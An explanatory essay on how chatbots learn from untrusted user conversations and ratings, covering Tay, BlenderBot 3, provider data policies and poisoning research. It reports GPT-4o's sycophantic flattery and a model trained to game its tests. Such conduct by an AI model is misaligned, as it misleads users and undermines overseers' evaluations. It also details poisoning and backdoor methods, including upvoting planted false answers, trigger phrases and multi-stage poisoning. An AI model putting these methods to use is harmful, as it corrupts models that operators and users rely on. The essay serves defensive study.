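# Learning from Untrusted Conversations: How Chatbots Can Choose What and Whom to Learn From

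## How a deployed chatbot learns from the people who use it

A chatbot such as ChatGPT or Claude is a language model that people use through a messaging window. The model consists of a very large set of numbers, called weights, and code that uses them to predict the next word of a reply. Training adjusts the weights slightly, over and over, to improve the predictions. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT and our foundation models are developed* explains that the model keeps the adjusted weights but no copy of the text it was trained on.

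A chatbot's weights normally don't change after release. If a user tells the chatbot that it has the date of a battle wrong, it may use the right date for the rest of that conversation, because it reads the earlier messages before each reply. The next user will get the wrong date again. For the correction to last, the operator (whoever runs the chatbot) has to build a way to get it from the conversation back to the model.

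Operators have good reasons to build a chatbot that learns from its users. In *BlenderBot 3*, Shuster, Xu and colleagues (2022) argued that conversations with paid workers do not ultimately scale and may not reflect what real users care about. But anyone can talk to a public chatbot, and some people will give careless feedback or try to make the chatbot worse. *Untrusted interaction data* are messages, corrections and ratings from people whose honesty and care the operator cannot assume. *Adversarial teaching* is the deliberate use of these ordinary channels to make a model learn something false or harmful. An operator who wants to benefit from the data has to decide which data and which users the chatbot should learn from.

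### The routes from a conversation to the model

The most direct way for a chatbot to learn from its users is to train on the text of their chats. This is a form of fine-tuning, which is further training of a finished model on a smaller, more specific set of examples. In the simplest version, the model learns to imitate the human side of the conversation. Shuster and colleagues point out that this works when both sides play similar parts, and that it gave large improvements in LIGHT, a text-adventure game with real players. It does not suit an assistant, because a model that imitates people asking for help with their code would learn to ask for help instead of giving it. The operator then has to train on something else, such as replies that went well or better replies that somebody wrote afterwards.

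Ratings are the second route. Most chatbots put a thumbs up and a thumbs down beside each reply, and an operator can use the clicks for preference tuning, which makes highly rated responses more likely and poorly rated ones less likely. The operator can also first train a reward model, a separate model that predicts how people would rate a response, and then use its scores to select training data or guide the chatbot's training. A reward model is useful because it generalizes from a small number of ratings, but this is also a hazard, since a click on one reply can change the scores of replies to questions that the person who clicked never asked.

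Many users never press the feedback buttons, but they do rephrase a question that the chatbot misunderstood, or tell it that they meant the other file. *OpenClaw-RL* (2026) describes a system that trains an agent (a model that carries out tasks as well as chatting) on whatever it receives after each action, including the user's next message, so users teach it whether or not they mean to. The system extracts an evaluative signal from the user's message (roughly, whether the last action was good) and a directive signal (roughly, what the agent should have done instead).

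An operator can collect any of this material for months and train on it all at once, or can update the weights continuously while people use the model. Defences need to treat live updating as a separate route, because it leaves no time for someone to inspect the data before the model trains on it.

In the last route, the chatbot saves notes and rereads them later, without changing its weights. In BlenderBot 3, a user who typed "Yes, it's all true, my cat is black!" might cause the system to store the note "I have a black cat." Notes like this usually belong to one user, so what the chatbot learns is *private*, meaning it changes the chatbot's behaviour only for that user. An attacker can poison a memory too, but the damage is less likely to spread when each user has a separate one.

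A *shared* lesson changes the model for everyone. When one set of weights serves all customers, chat text, ratings, next-message feedback and live updates all produce shared lessons. But the route alone doesn't determine whether a lesson is shared. *OpenClaw-RL* places its personal agents on their owners' devices, where an update to the weights can be as private as a saved note.

### Tay

Microsoft's Tay is the best-known case of users turning a chatbot bad, and one of the hardest to interpret. Microsoft released Tay on Twitter on 23 March 2016 as entertainment for Americans aged 18 to 24. Fortune (2016) reported that day that Tay would get smarter the more people talked to it, and that it would record conversations to tailor its speech to particular people. Two days later, Tay was offline and Microsoft was apologising for Tay's tweets.

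Microsoft's *Learning from Tay's introduction* (2016) is the company's account of the chatbot's launch. Its researchers ran a chatbot in China, XiaoIce, with some 40 million users, and wanted to know whether a similar chatbot would work in a very different culture. They built "a lot of filtering" into Tay, ran user studies with diverse groups, and stress-tested it to make it pleasant to talk to. They then sought a larger group of users because they expected Tay to improve through more interaction. Within 24 hours of launch, the company wrote, "a coordinated attack by a subset of people exploited a vulnerability in Tay". Microsoft said it had prepared for many kinds of abuse but had made "a critical oversight" for this attack.

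Microsoft never fully described the vulnerability. A spokesperson told the trade publication eWeek only that some users had coordinated to abuse Tay's "commenting skills". eWeek's *Microsoft 'Deeply Sorry' for Tay's Twitter Rants* reports that the account first repeated what other people said and eventually generated offensive remarks of its own.

Parroting and generating need different fixes. A chatbot that repeats a slur on request has learned nothing, and blocking the output is enough to stop it. If it produces the slur for the next user because of what the last one typed, something in the system has changed, and the operator has to find the change and undo it. The public record does not show how much of Tay's behaviour was of each kind, so Tay is weak evidence about how easily users can retrain a model. It is better evidence about the limits of testing, since filters, user studies and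 stress tests all failed to reveal what hostile users found within a day.

### BlenderBot 3

Six years later Meta's AI researchers tried again, more cautiously. They put BlenderBot 3, a model with 175 billion parameters, or weights, on a public website for adults in the United States. Their stated aim was to learn from the conversations. The paper's title describes an agent that "continually" learns, but a footnote explains that they would train the model in successive large batches rather than update it online, so an insult from one user could not change the weights used in someone else's chat the next day.

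Visitors first agreed to terms that let the researchers release selected conversations, and they could untick a box to keep a conversation out of the record. Each reply had thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. A thumbs down opened a menu of reasons (off topic, nonsensical or incorrect, rude, looks like spam, other). The bot then gave a templated apology and sometimes asked what it could have done better. One disliked reply could therefore yield a rating, a category and a written comment.

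A separate safety classifier and a keyword list checked the bot's drafts and the user's messages, and the bot changed the subject if a draft or message looked unsafe. These checks protected the conversation in progress but did not filter data for the next round of training. For that, the team planned to consider each user's overall behaviour and give less weight to low-quality or malicious feedback.

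Before the launch, the team had paid crowdworkers to talk to smaller models and correct them, in order to find out which kinds of feedback teach the most. Human evaluators judged 33.2% of the replies from BlenderBot 2, an older model with three billion parameters, to be good. The same model then learned from each kind of feedback:

| What the model learned from | Good replies |
|---|---|
| No feedback | 33.2% |
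| Thumbs up or down (two training methods) | 36.1% and 37.8% |
| Free-text comments | 37.0% |
| Better replies written by the worker | 40.3% |
| Corrections to the step that failed, such as a bad search query | 42.0% |
| Step corrections and thumbs together | 47.0% |

Feedback collected on small models also helped the large one, and the public version of BlenderBot 3 launched with the step corrections already in its training. The feedback came from paid workers following instructions, so the figures show what cooperative teachers can achieve. The most useful feedback in the table is mostly the kind that lets users supply the most content, which complicates defence. A hostile user can put any falsehood in a written correction, whereas a thumbs up or down can only count for or against an existing reply.

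### What the large providers do now

Training on users' conversations has since become ordinary practice. According to OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance*, the company further trains ChatGPT on people's chats unless they opt out, but excludes business customers' data unless they opt in. Anthropic moved in the same direction in August 2025. Its *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy* (2025) gave existing users until 8 October to choose whether to allow training on their chats, and lengthened storage from 30 days to five years for those who agreed. Anthropic presented the change as a choice, while Open Terms Archive's *Claude.ai switches to opt-out consent model for personal data usage* describes it as a move from training only with explicit permission to training unless the user switches it off.

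When Google's Keep Activity setting is on, the company may use chats to train its models, according to its *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* and the accompanying answers. Turning it off stops most of this, but the settings do not govern Google's use of chats to create anonymised data for improving its services. In *Making AI Work Harder for Europeans* (2025), Meta announced that it would train on questions people in the EU asked Meta AI, as it had done elsewhere since launch. It gave Europeans a form for objecting, but users in the United States had no equivalent when Briceño (2025) compared the companies' policies for the fact-checking site PolitiFact.

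Giving feedback can override a user's choice to opt out. If a ChatGPT user who has opted out rates a reply, OpenAI may train on the entire conversation. When a user submits feedback to Google, the company also collects up to the last 24 hours of chats, even if Keep Activity is off. Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?* says that when a user gives a thumbs up or thumbs down, the company stores the whole conversation for up to five years and may train on this feedback. These exceptions limit the privacy that opting out provides, and they also give adversaries a way to submit conversations of their choice for possible training.

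The public can see little of what happens to the conversation after that. Google gives the most detail about human review. Its reviewers read a subset of chats, judge whether the replies were poor, inaccurate or harmful, and suggest better ones, which Google uses to improve later responses. At least for those chats, the chatbot learns from a trained reviewer's judgment rather than directly from the user.

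The European Union now requires a little more disclosure. AI providers must report on a template whether they trained on user interactions, as the European Commission's *General FAQ* explains. In OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026), the company answered no for conversations with that model and yes for conversations in its other products, naming ChatGPT and its coding agent, Codex. Data collection ended on 6 August, before the model reached the EU market on 3 September, so the chats in its training data came from people talking to earlier models. This looks like learning in batches, as with BlenderBot 3.

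The companies' descriptions of filtering are mainly about privacy and law. OpenAI's summary describes removing personal information and illegal content, and refers generally to "quality and safety". The company also filters out hate speech and spam, but it describes those filters as applying to text from the public internet. Anthropic's *How Do You Use Personal Data in Model Training?* describes tools that filter or obscure sensitive data. Meta removes duplicates and "low-quality content" but does not explain what counts as low quality. None of these documents describes a check for users who are trying to teach the model something false. The companies may well have such checks, and publishing a description would help the people the checks are meant to stop. An outsider also cannot learn from these documents what share of chats ends up in training, how much a thumbs-up or thumbs-down counts,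 or whether there is a limit on what one account can contribute.

One privacy measure may make it harder to judge which users to trust. Anthropic detaches chats from the user's ID before using them, and does not combine a person's feedback with that person's other conversations. The Meta researchers' plan for BlenderBot 3 depended on looking at a user's messages together. Anthropic could score accounts before it removes the IDs, but it does not say whether it does.

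### Learning while in use

These policies don't suggest that any major provider's model changes its weights while people are talking to it, but some research systems already do this. In *CLaaS*, Fallah, Naihin and colleagues (2026) built one that runs behind an ordinary chat interface. It saves each conversation with a score in a buffer. A second process repeatedly draws small batches from the buffer and uses them to adjust an adapter, a small set of extra weights attached to the main model. The system then loads the new adapter into the running server.

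They tested it on Qwen3-8B, a small open model, which had to follow several complicated rules from its operator while another model played a user trying to talk it out of them. This attacker adapted as the defender improved. Without any learning, the model followed the rules in 27.2% of 100 such scenarios. Adding examples from earlier scenarios to its prompt did not help (24.1%), but the best of three methods for updating its weights raised compliance to 75.2%. How long the buffer kept conversations also mattered. With one of the other methods, results improved as the system reused conversations for up to 25 updates, but training became unstable when it kept them for 50.

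So a model can learn live from hostile users and become harder to manipulate. But in this case the attackers only wrote the messages, and an automatic verifier scored each reply by checking it against the rules. Few real conversations come with a verifier, since no program can reliably tell whether advice about a quarrel with a landlord was any good. Systems such as *OpenClaw-RL* take the grade from the user's next message instead, so a hostile user can influence both what the model learns from and how its replies are graded. Whether an operator updates its model live or in yearly batches, it needs a rule for which messages, corrections and ratings may change the model, and which users they may come from.

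## What counts as contamination, and why honest users do not simply dilute it

*Contamination* is a lasting change in a model that user input causes and that the operator would reject if it knew how the change arose. The definition covers more than falsehoods, because users can also teach a chatbot to flatter them or to write insecure code. It does not depend on the user's intent, because well-meaning users can do the same damage as malicious ones.

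A change is lasting if it persists after the conversation ends. Tay's repetition of slurs on request doesn't count, and neither does the effect of most jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to break its rules. Both can still lead to contamination if the operator later trains on the transcript.

To count as contamination, the harm also has to come from user input. A bug in the training code may do just as much harm, but no rule about users will prevent it. Random rating errors usually do less harm. People sometimes click the wrong rating button, which makes the feedback noisier without pushing the model in one direction. But if a badly designed page led people to click thumbs down by mistake whenever a reply was long, the errors would all push the same way, and the model could learn to be curt.

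Whether something counts as contamination doesn't depend on the user's motive. Suppose a user sincerely believes in putting butter on burns, and corrects the chatbot when it recommends cold water. The correction does no harm if the chatbot ignores it. But if the operator trains on it and the chatbot starts recommending butter, that is contamination, just as it would be if a prankster had submitted the correction. Motive matters more when the operator chooses a defence, since an honest person is unlikely to submit the same correction two hundred times.

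Differences of taste normally don't count as contamination. If a model becomes terser because most raters prefer short answers, the operator could learn exactly how this happened and not object. Legitimate corrections are even more clearly acceptable. If a user supplies the right date for a battle and the model keeps it, the system is doing what the operator built it to do.

Experiments can't measure contamination directly because its definition depends on a hypothetical judgment. Researchers instead pick a behaviour that practically any operator would reject, try to teach it to a model, and report how often the model then shows it, which they call the attack success rate.

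### A true fact that the operator doesn't want

Suppose former employees of a chatbot company organise a campaign to teach its chatbot that the company once leaked customers' messages. The leak really happened, but the chatbot never mentions it. The campaigners upvote replies that mention the leak and submit corrections to replies that leave it out.

An operator that cares mainly about accuracy would check the claim, find it true and keep the lesson, so the lesson would not be contamination. Another operator could reasonably hold that organised groups should not be able to edit its model at all, even with true claims, and for that operator the same lesson is contamination. An operator could also reject the lesson simply because it is embarrassing. The definition counts this as contamination too, which is a weakness because it lets a company describe fair criticism as an attack. It is still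 the practical definition for studying defences, because the operator decides what goes into training. But a successful defence only keeps the model close to what the operator wants, which may not be the truth.

The campaign could also change the chatbot too much. If the chatbot starts mentioning the leak to people who ask for a lasagne recipe, almost any operator would want to undo the change, even though everything the chatbot says about the leak is true. A check for false statements would miss this problem, and a check for coordinated behaviour would catch it but would also flag a reasonable version of the campaign.

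### A language with too many thumbs down

*Lost in Translation*, a post on the blog of the translation company Ciklopea, repeats a popular story that GPT stopped speaking Croatian because Croatian users downvoted too many of its replies. The post gives no source, and the story may well be untrue. It is still a good test of the definition of contamination, because what it describes could happen without anyone doing anything wrong.

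Honest, accurate ratings can still contaminate a chatbot's training. Suppose a chatbot writes clumsy Croatian, and Croatian speakers click thumbs down to say so. A thumbs down doesn't record the reason for the complaint. If nearly all the replies in Croatian have low ratings, preference tuning can push the model towards better Croatian or towards answering in English, which may be much easier to learn. If the model switches to English, the users don't get the better Croatian they wanted. An operator who traced the switch back to their complaints would surely reject it, so it counts as contamination.

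Collecting feedback in another form might not solve the problem, because people express dissatisfaction differently in different languages. *Beyond Fluent Responses* (2026) tested automatic detectors of unhappy users. In English, the best detector compared a user's message with the same user's previous one, which helped it detect repeated requests. This advantage disappeared in the other languages tested, where detectors did better when they were also given the chatbot's reply. An operator that tuned its detector on English could therefore misjudge users' satisfaction more often in some communities than in others.

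### GPT-4o and the users who liked flattery

In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then its flagship model for ChatGPT, because the new version flattered people. OpenAI's first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, described the replies as "overly supportive but disingenuous" and blamed too much focus on short-term feedback. Its fuller account of 2 May, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), added that the model had validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions.

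OpenAI scores its models' responses with several reward signals during training, and the April update added one based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI believed the changes in the update had together weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". The company wrote that user feedback can favour agreeable replies and had probably amplified the shift towards sycophancy.

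The thumbs signal is one of several suspected causes of the flattery. The update also included changes to memory and fresher data, and OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment. The account describes no experiment in which OpenAI removed only the thumbs signal, so nobody outside the company can tell how much of the flattery came from users' clicks.

Users' thumbs ratings are suspect for independent reasons, though. Lambert (2025), in *Sycophancy and the art of the model*, guessed that OpenAI had trained a reward model to predict these ratings, and that it was then too easy for GPT-4o to score well on. He also quoted the AI researcher John Schulman, who thought that sycophancy probably results when the same person writes the prompt and judges the answer. This is always the case with thumbs in a chat window. For example, a user who has just described a quarrel with their sister is rating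 the chatbot's verdict on their own behaviour.

Under the definition, the episode was contamination to the extent that users' ratings caused it. The change was in the model's weights, so it affected everyone, and OpenAI rejected it once the company saw the results. No one had attacked the model. OpenAI shares responsibility with its users because it decided how much their ratings should count.

The company's checks before the release also relied on users' approval. Its A/B tests gave the new version to a small number of people and looked at thumbs, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns. These users seemed to like the model, which is unsurprising if training had already pushed it towards whatever users like. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its release process and went ahead. It completed the rollout on Friday 25 April and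 realised by Sunday that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began a full rollback on Monday, which took about a day.

Sycophancy has persisted since that version of GPT-4o. Anthropic reported sycophantic behaviour in 38% of conversations about spirituality and 25% of those about relationships, in a passage that the programmer Simon Willison quoted in May 2026. These figures don't show where the behaviour came from. But if honest raters share a preference for flattery, adding more of them will only strengthen the signal in favour of it.

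### What an ordinary attacker controls

Deliberate attacks might seem harder, since a thumbs-up can only reward what the chatbot has already written. Much of the research on attacks assumes the attacker has more power, such as the ability to write whole training examples. *LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) instead studies an attacker with an ordinary account, who chooses the prompt and rates the model's reply but can't edit it.

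The prompt still gives the attacker a lot of indirect control, because chatbots follow instructions. The attacker can write a request that makes the model about equally likely to give a true answer or a false one, then upvote the false answer whenever it appears. After training on these ratings, the model may give the false answer even to an ordinary question without the attacker's wording. *Poisoned examples* are training examples that an attacker has written, prompted or rated to contaminate the model.

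It might seem simpler to order the model to give the false answer every time, but that would teach it very little. Preference tuning compares the model with a frozen copy of itself from before the training. For a prompt x and a reply y, the quantity that an upvote pushes upwards is

r(x, y) = log [ probability of y now / probability of y in the frozen copy ].

If the frozen copy always gives the false reply, this ratio cannot rise. If the frozen copy gives it half the time, the probability can double. The attacker also wants the prompt to resemble the question that other users will ask, so that what the chatbot learns from it affects its replies to them.

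Chatbots are easy to put into this undecided state. When Hillel and colleagues tried it, GPT-5 gave the attacker's answer 43% of the time. Of two smaller open models, Qwen 2.5-7B gave it 47% of the time, and Zephyr-7B-beta included it in 68% of replies.

An attacker can be expected to control at least the prompt and the rating. If the operator also accepts written corrections or trains on the user's messages, the attacker controls those too.

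### The dilution argument

A simple argument for not worrying about contamination is that honest users far outnumber attackers, and each user's influence on the model is proportional to their share of the training data. By this reasoning, if 100 out of a million equally active users are hostile, they supply 0.01% of the data and should have about 0.01% of the influence.

The claim about numbers is plausible, although the number of ratings matters more than the number of people. Lambert wrote that he had long wondered who regularly clicks the thumbs-up button. If most honest users never do, a persistent attacker has a larger share of the ratings than of the users. An attacker can also open many accounts. But on a service with hundreds of millions of users, honest ratings could still far outnumber hostile ones.

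The claim that influence is proportional to share is much weaker, because the examples in a training set don't all measure the same thing. Training averages over many examples, and one odd value normally moves an average very little when the other values measure the same quantity. But someone who upvotes a good lasagne recipe makes good recipes more likely and does nothing to contradict a false claim about interest rates. If only the attacker's examples concern interest rates, the attacker has almost all the influence on that question, even with a tiny share of the data.

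### Two hundred bad ratings

In their main experiments, Hillel and colleagues tested this by training Zephyr-7B-beta on 2,000 examples, of which 200 were poisoned and the rest came from a public collection of ordinary preference data. They trained it with KTO, a form of preference tuning that learns from single thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings. They tried to teach the model that an invented animal was real, that certain fake financial news was true, and to write code that skips a standard security check.

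To find out how much preference tuning could teach at best, they first let the attacker put chosen replies straight into the training set. The model then picked the false statement about the invented animal in 97% of multiple-choice questions, and repeated the falsehood in 93% of its answers to open-ended ones. With ordinary user access, the results depended heavily on how they asked:

| What the attacker taught | Choice between two answers | Open-ended question |
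|---|---|---|
| An invented animal is real | 51% or 65%, depending on the prompt (5% before the attack) | Model kept its old answers |
| Fake financial news | 80.7% (34% without poisoned data) | Model kept its old answers |
| Insecure code | 53% | 60% |

Each multiple-choice question had only two options, so a model that guessed would score 50%. At 51%, the model had gone from firmly rejecting the invented animal to answering at about chance, but not to accepting that it existed. That is still a large change for 200 ratings, and it did not show up on a standard test of general knowledge, where the model's score stayed at around 60%.

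To test dilution directly, they also varied the amount of clean data. With 100 poisoned examples about financial news among 10,000 clean ones, the model still chose the fake news 73% of the time. Cutting the poisoned share from 10% to about 1% reduced the rise over the 34% baseline only from 47 percentage points to 39. If influence were proportional to share, the rise would have fallen to about five points. Hillel and colleagues suggest that the clean examples can't cancel the poisoned ones because the poisoned ones all push in one direction while the clean ones push in unrelated directions.

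The attack was much less effective when the model had to answer in its own words. With up to 5,000 examples, up to 40% of them poisoned, the model went back to its original answers about the invented animal and the financial news. In a preliminary run with 10,000 examples, half of them poisoned, it gave false answers 16% of the time. An attacker who needs thousands of poisoned ratings to achieve this poses little threat to a large service.

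Insecure code is the worrying exception. Hillel and colleagues suggest that the model could already skip the security check, so the attacker only had to make it do so more often. If this is right, ratings are a poor way to teach a chatbot new facts but a better way to bring out bad behaviour it has already learned, such as flattery.

The attack was also weaker with another training method, DPO, which learns from pairs of replies. Hillel and colleagues call the effect comparable, but they report 11% for multiple choice and 5% for open-ended answers, well below what they found with KTO. They simulated the attacker's records instead of attacking a live service, where the operator might have safeguards. The experiment didn't include honest users who asked about the same animal and rated the true answer highly. Dilution would be most likely to work in that case, and a few hundred such users might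 have been enough to undo the attack.

### A fixed number of documents

Dilution might still work at a much larger scale, since commercial models train on far more than 10,000 examples. The largest test of this examined pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, in which a model learns from huge amounts of text. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 models from scratch, ranging from 600 million to 13 billion parameters. As is usual, the larger models trained on proportionally more text. Each training set contained 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents.

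The documents taught the models a *backdoor*, a behaviour that appears only when the prompt contains a particular phrase, the trigger. The models produced gibberish after the trigger and wrote normally otherwise. The attack failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 on every size of model, although the largest had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. Those 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the text for the smallest model at its standard amount of training, and 0.00016% for the largest.

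Chatbots learn from their users after pretraining, so the fine-tuning results are closer to learning from user feedback. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to refuse harmful requests unless the prompt contained a trigger. When they increased the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples, the attack's success still depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples. The same was true of GPT-3.5 Turbo when they fine-tuned it through OpenAI's public service.

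A trigger protects the attack from dilution much as an obscure topic does. Honest text never contains the trigger, so it never shows the model what to do when the trigger appears. The number of honest examples therefore makes little difference.

These attackers had more power than a ChatGPT user, because they wrote the poisoned documents themselves. The backdoors were also simple, and Souly and colleagues did not check whether backdoors planted in pretraining would survive the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant. They did train a 6.9-billion-parameter model to switch from English to German after a trigger, then continued training it on clean text alone. The backdoor slowly weakened, at a rate that depended on how they had mixed in the poisoned data. So clean data may help more after the poisoned data than alongside it.

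### Attacks at more than one stage

Sanderson, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training*, studied attacks that poison more than one stage of training. They trained models with between 1.7 and 8 billion parameters in two common steps: supervised fine-tuning, in which the model imitates example replies, and then preference training, with either DPO or a separate reward model. An operator that trains on both chat text and ratings could take in user data at both steps.

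The attackers wanted the model to answer harmful questions whenever a certain phrase appeared. They poisoned 2% of the refusal examples in supervised fine-tuning, about 90 examples, and the attack succeeded over 90% of the time. Clean preference training then reduced the success rate to nearly zero. An operator who tested the model at that point would conclude that the attack had failed.

But the backdoor remained in some form. On the smallest model, poisoning only the refusal examples, up to 4% of them, gave a success rate of 0% after clean DPO. Poisoning only the DPO data, at 1.5%, gave 92.8%. Poisoning 0.5% of the refusal examples and 1% of the DPO data gave 100%. The datasets differ in size, so the two attacks that total 1.5% may have used different numbers of examples. The contrast was sharper with a reward model. Poisoning 5% of its data or poisoning the fine-tuning stage achieved almost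 nothing alone, but doing both produced a strong attack on the larger models, though not on the smallest.

Sanderson and colleagues call this the "single-attacker illusion", but the name is slightly misleading. The attacks only strengthened each other when they used the same trigger, which requires one attacker or several who coordinate. When separate attackers used different triggers, the later-stage attack dominated, and with a reward model even that attack had very little effect. So one coordinated group that submits both chats and ratings is a greater threat than many unrelated attackers. An operator who checks each dataset separately may find too little poison in either one to worry about.

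### When clean data strengthen the poison

Diluting poisoned data with clean data can even make it more harmful. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Homeopathic Learning*, found poisoned data that had no effect on its own but created a backdoor once they added clean data.

In their main experiment, they told Qwen3-8B, an open model, to speak only German, and then had it continue 5,000 lists of numbers for a user called Michael. The lists contained no German. A fresh copy of Qwen3-8B trained on these lists never answered ordinary questions in German. The researchers then added 100,000 lists that the model had written for other users without the German instruction. A copy trained on both sets answered in German 72% of the time if the prompt mentioned Michael, and never if it didn't. Training for longer on the original 5,000 lists alone did not have this effect, so the extra training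 steps were not the cause.

Passing on a habit through unrelated data like this is called subliminal learning, and it requires both models to start from the same weights. But the effect of the clean data does not depend on subliminal learning. Clarke and colleagues also trained Qwen3-8B on 600 answers to Michael that gave obsolete names for American birds. When they added 20,000 examples in which other users got names still in use today, the share of replies to Michael in a 19th-century style rose from 8.1% to 71.9%.

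Their explanation is that the clean examples settle an ambiguity. If every German-flavoured example is a list of numbers for Michael, the examples don't show whether the German goes with the lists or with the name. In training, the model links it to the lists, because they are the larger and more obvious feature, so no German appears when Michael asks about something else. Adding clean lists for Alice and others shows that lists don't go with German, so the model links the German to Michael's name instead.

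Clarke and colleagues put this into a simple formula for L, the fraction of the habit that the model shows when it sees the trigger:

L = 1 / (1 + c/P + c/(a + qC))

P is the number of poisoned examples and C the number of clean ones. q ranges from 0, if the clean examples are unrelated to the poisoned task, to 1, if they match it exactly. The constants a and c represent how hard it is to change the model's behavior on the task and its response to the trigger, respectively, and c is much larger. With illustrative values of a = 50 and c = 1,500, 5,000 poisoned examples alone give L = 3%. Adding 100,000 matching clean examples raises L to 76%, but adding unrelated ones leaves it at 3%. With only 100 poisoned examples, L can't exceed about 6%, however much clean data there is.

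The experiments show the same pattern. Replacing the clean lists with general instruction data produced no German, and removing the names from all the examples also eliminated the effect. Qwen3-8B needed about 500 poisoned lists before it learned anything. The formula does not explain everything, since enough poisoned examples sometimes worked without any clean data.

It is unclear how much this matters for chatbots that learn from their users. Conversation data suits the attack, because many people ask for the same kinds of task and an attacker could add a distinctive phrase that nobody else uses. But Clarke and colleagues supplied the training replies themselves, and did not test an attacker who controls only prompts and ratings. Their language models had only four and eight billion parameters, and the German backdoor disappeared when they used a simpler training algorithm. In very large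 datasets with very little poison, adding clean data weakened the attack again once the average batch contained less than one poisoned example. A provider with millions of conversations might be in that position.

Ordinary dilution has also worked in other studies. Clarke and colleagues cite one in which attackers who controlled less than about 5% of the preference data failed to create a general-purpose backdoor, and another in which taking a quarter of the data from an unbiased source almost stopped subliminal learning. So an honest majority sometimes protects a model, but an operator can't count on it without knowing what the honest examples are about.

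The result also means that training a spare copy of the model on a suspicious batch of conversations alone may not show how much harm the batch would do when mixed with ordinary ones. Clarke and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on examples of a model gaming its tests under a system prompt that told it to do so. After training on these examples alone, Qwen3-8B gave misaligned answers under that prompt 6.7% of the time, up from 4.3% before training. When the examples made up only a fifth of the data and the rest were clean answers to similar tasks, the figure was 15.7%. A useful test therefore has to include the ordinary conversations that the suspicious ones will join.

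## Filtering messages by what they say

A *content filter* is a rule or model that accepts or rejects a training example based on its content. An operator can use one without knowing anything about the user, so it works on anonymous messages and on a user's first conversation.

The operator first scores each example. A keyword list does this crudely. A safety classifier, a model trained to recognise abusive or dangerous text, estimates the probability that the example is unsafe, and a reward model predicts its rating. The operator then sets a threshold. A filter that rejects everything with at least a 50% chance of being unsafe will accept an example that scores 49%. Lowering the threshold to 20% would reject that example, but also more of the honest ones.

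The operator also has to decide what to do with the examples that fail. The simplest choice is to discard them. The operator can instead give them less weight in training, so they change the model less. Another option is to relabel them, such as by keeping a hostile question and replacing the chatbot's rude reply with a good one. The operator can also train against them, which makes the model less likely to produce similar replies. Relabelling and training against bad examples both use some of the information in hostile conversations that discarding would waste.

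### What people sent to BlenderBot 3

In *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions*, Xu, Ju and colleagues (2023) at Meta tried this on real conversations with BlenderBot 3, using them to train a successor, BlenderBot 3x. They analysed 227,637 conversations from the three and a half months after BlenderBot 3 launched in August 2022.

Xu and colleagues called a conversation adversarial if the website's safety classifier had flagged more than 5% of its messages, and standard otherwise. This split, which they admit is fairly arbitrary, makes 26% of the conversations adversarial. They also put the share of adversarial participants at about 30%, perhaps because the adversarial conversations contain 29% of the human messages. Neither figure will hold for every chatbot. People who came through a small advertising campaign before the launch and the press coverage were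 much less hostile.

Groups of three crowdworkers then judged about 13,000 of the messages:

| | Standard conversations | Adversarial conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Good human messages | 75.4% | 45.5% |
| Good chatbot replies | 85.5% | 77.2% |
| Inappropriate human messages | 4.8% | 23.0% |
| Inappropriate chatbot replies | 0.6% | 2.4% |

The chatbot wrote better messages than its users did, even in standard conversations, so it had little to gain from imitating them.

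The users' ratings were more reliable than their messages. Crowdworkers judged 89.7% of the replies with a thumbs up to be good, compared with 82.5% of unrated replies. Even in adversarial conversations, replies with a thumbs up tended to be better, and Xu and colleagues concluded that much of the feedback there was genuine. A thumbs down was harder to interpret, since crowdworkers thought 53% of the replies users had called nonsensical were good.

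### Training the filter

Xu and colleagues next trained a reward model to label any message as good or bad. They tried several sources of labels and tested each version against crowdworkers' judgments:

| Labels used for training | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Users' thumbs | 80.7% |
| Users' thumbs, without users who disagreed with the model too often | 82.0% |
| Crowdworkers' judgments | 88.8% |
| Crowdworkers' judgments and the remaining users' thumbs | 89.2% |

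The crowdworkers' judgments produced a much better filter than the users' thumbs ratings, although there were only about 23,000 judgments, compared with 94,000 ratings. Adding the ratings to the judgments gained just 0.4 points. The comparison somewhat favours the crowdworkers, because crowdworkers also supplied the test's correct answers. It also leaves out the hard cases, since the test included only messages on which all three judges agreed.

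The safety classifier also needed examples from real users. The version on the website had learned from public datasets, most of which came from paid workers. It had an F1 score of only 51.4 out of 100 on messages from the deployment. (F1 combines the share of unsafe messages a classifier catches with the share of flagged messages that are actually unsafe.) Retraining it on labelled messages from the deployment raised this to 98.4, though its score on an older test of adversarial messages fell from 86.2 to 78.7. The 51.4 understates how well the old classifier worked, because it had already checked replies on the website, so the unsafe ones left in the data were ones it had missed.

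### Good replies, bad replies and the Cringe loss

With these filters, Xu and colleagues compared ways of training on the deployment data, using a version of BlenderBot 3 with three billion parameters. They scored each result with the reward model, and separately by how closely its replies overlapped with ones that members of the lab had written:

| Deployment data added to training | Reward-model score | Overlap with expert replies |
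|---|---|---|
| None | 83.3% | 16.5 |
| All human messages | 79.0% | 15.3 |
| All chatbot replies | 84.2% | 16.6 |
| Replies with users' own thumbs | 85.1% | 15.2 |
| Replies labelled by a reward model trained on users' thumbs | 89.5% | 16.8 |
| Only the replies that the full reward model labelled good | 90.3% | 16.6 |
| Good and bad replies, labelled by the full reward model | 90.4% | 17.5 |
| The same, with a second round | 94.5% | 17.8 |

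Training on everything users typed made the chatbot worse, which is unsurprising because crowdworkers judged a third of those messages bad. Training directly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings helped little. Fewer than one reply in twenty had a rating, whereas a reward model trained on those ratings could label every reply and probably reduced the effect of some of the raters' mistakes.

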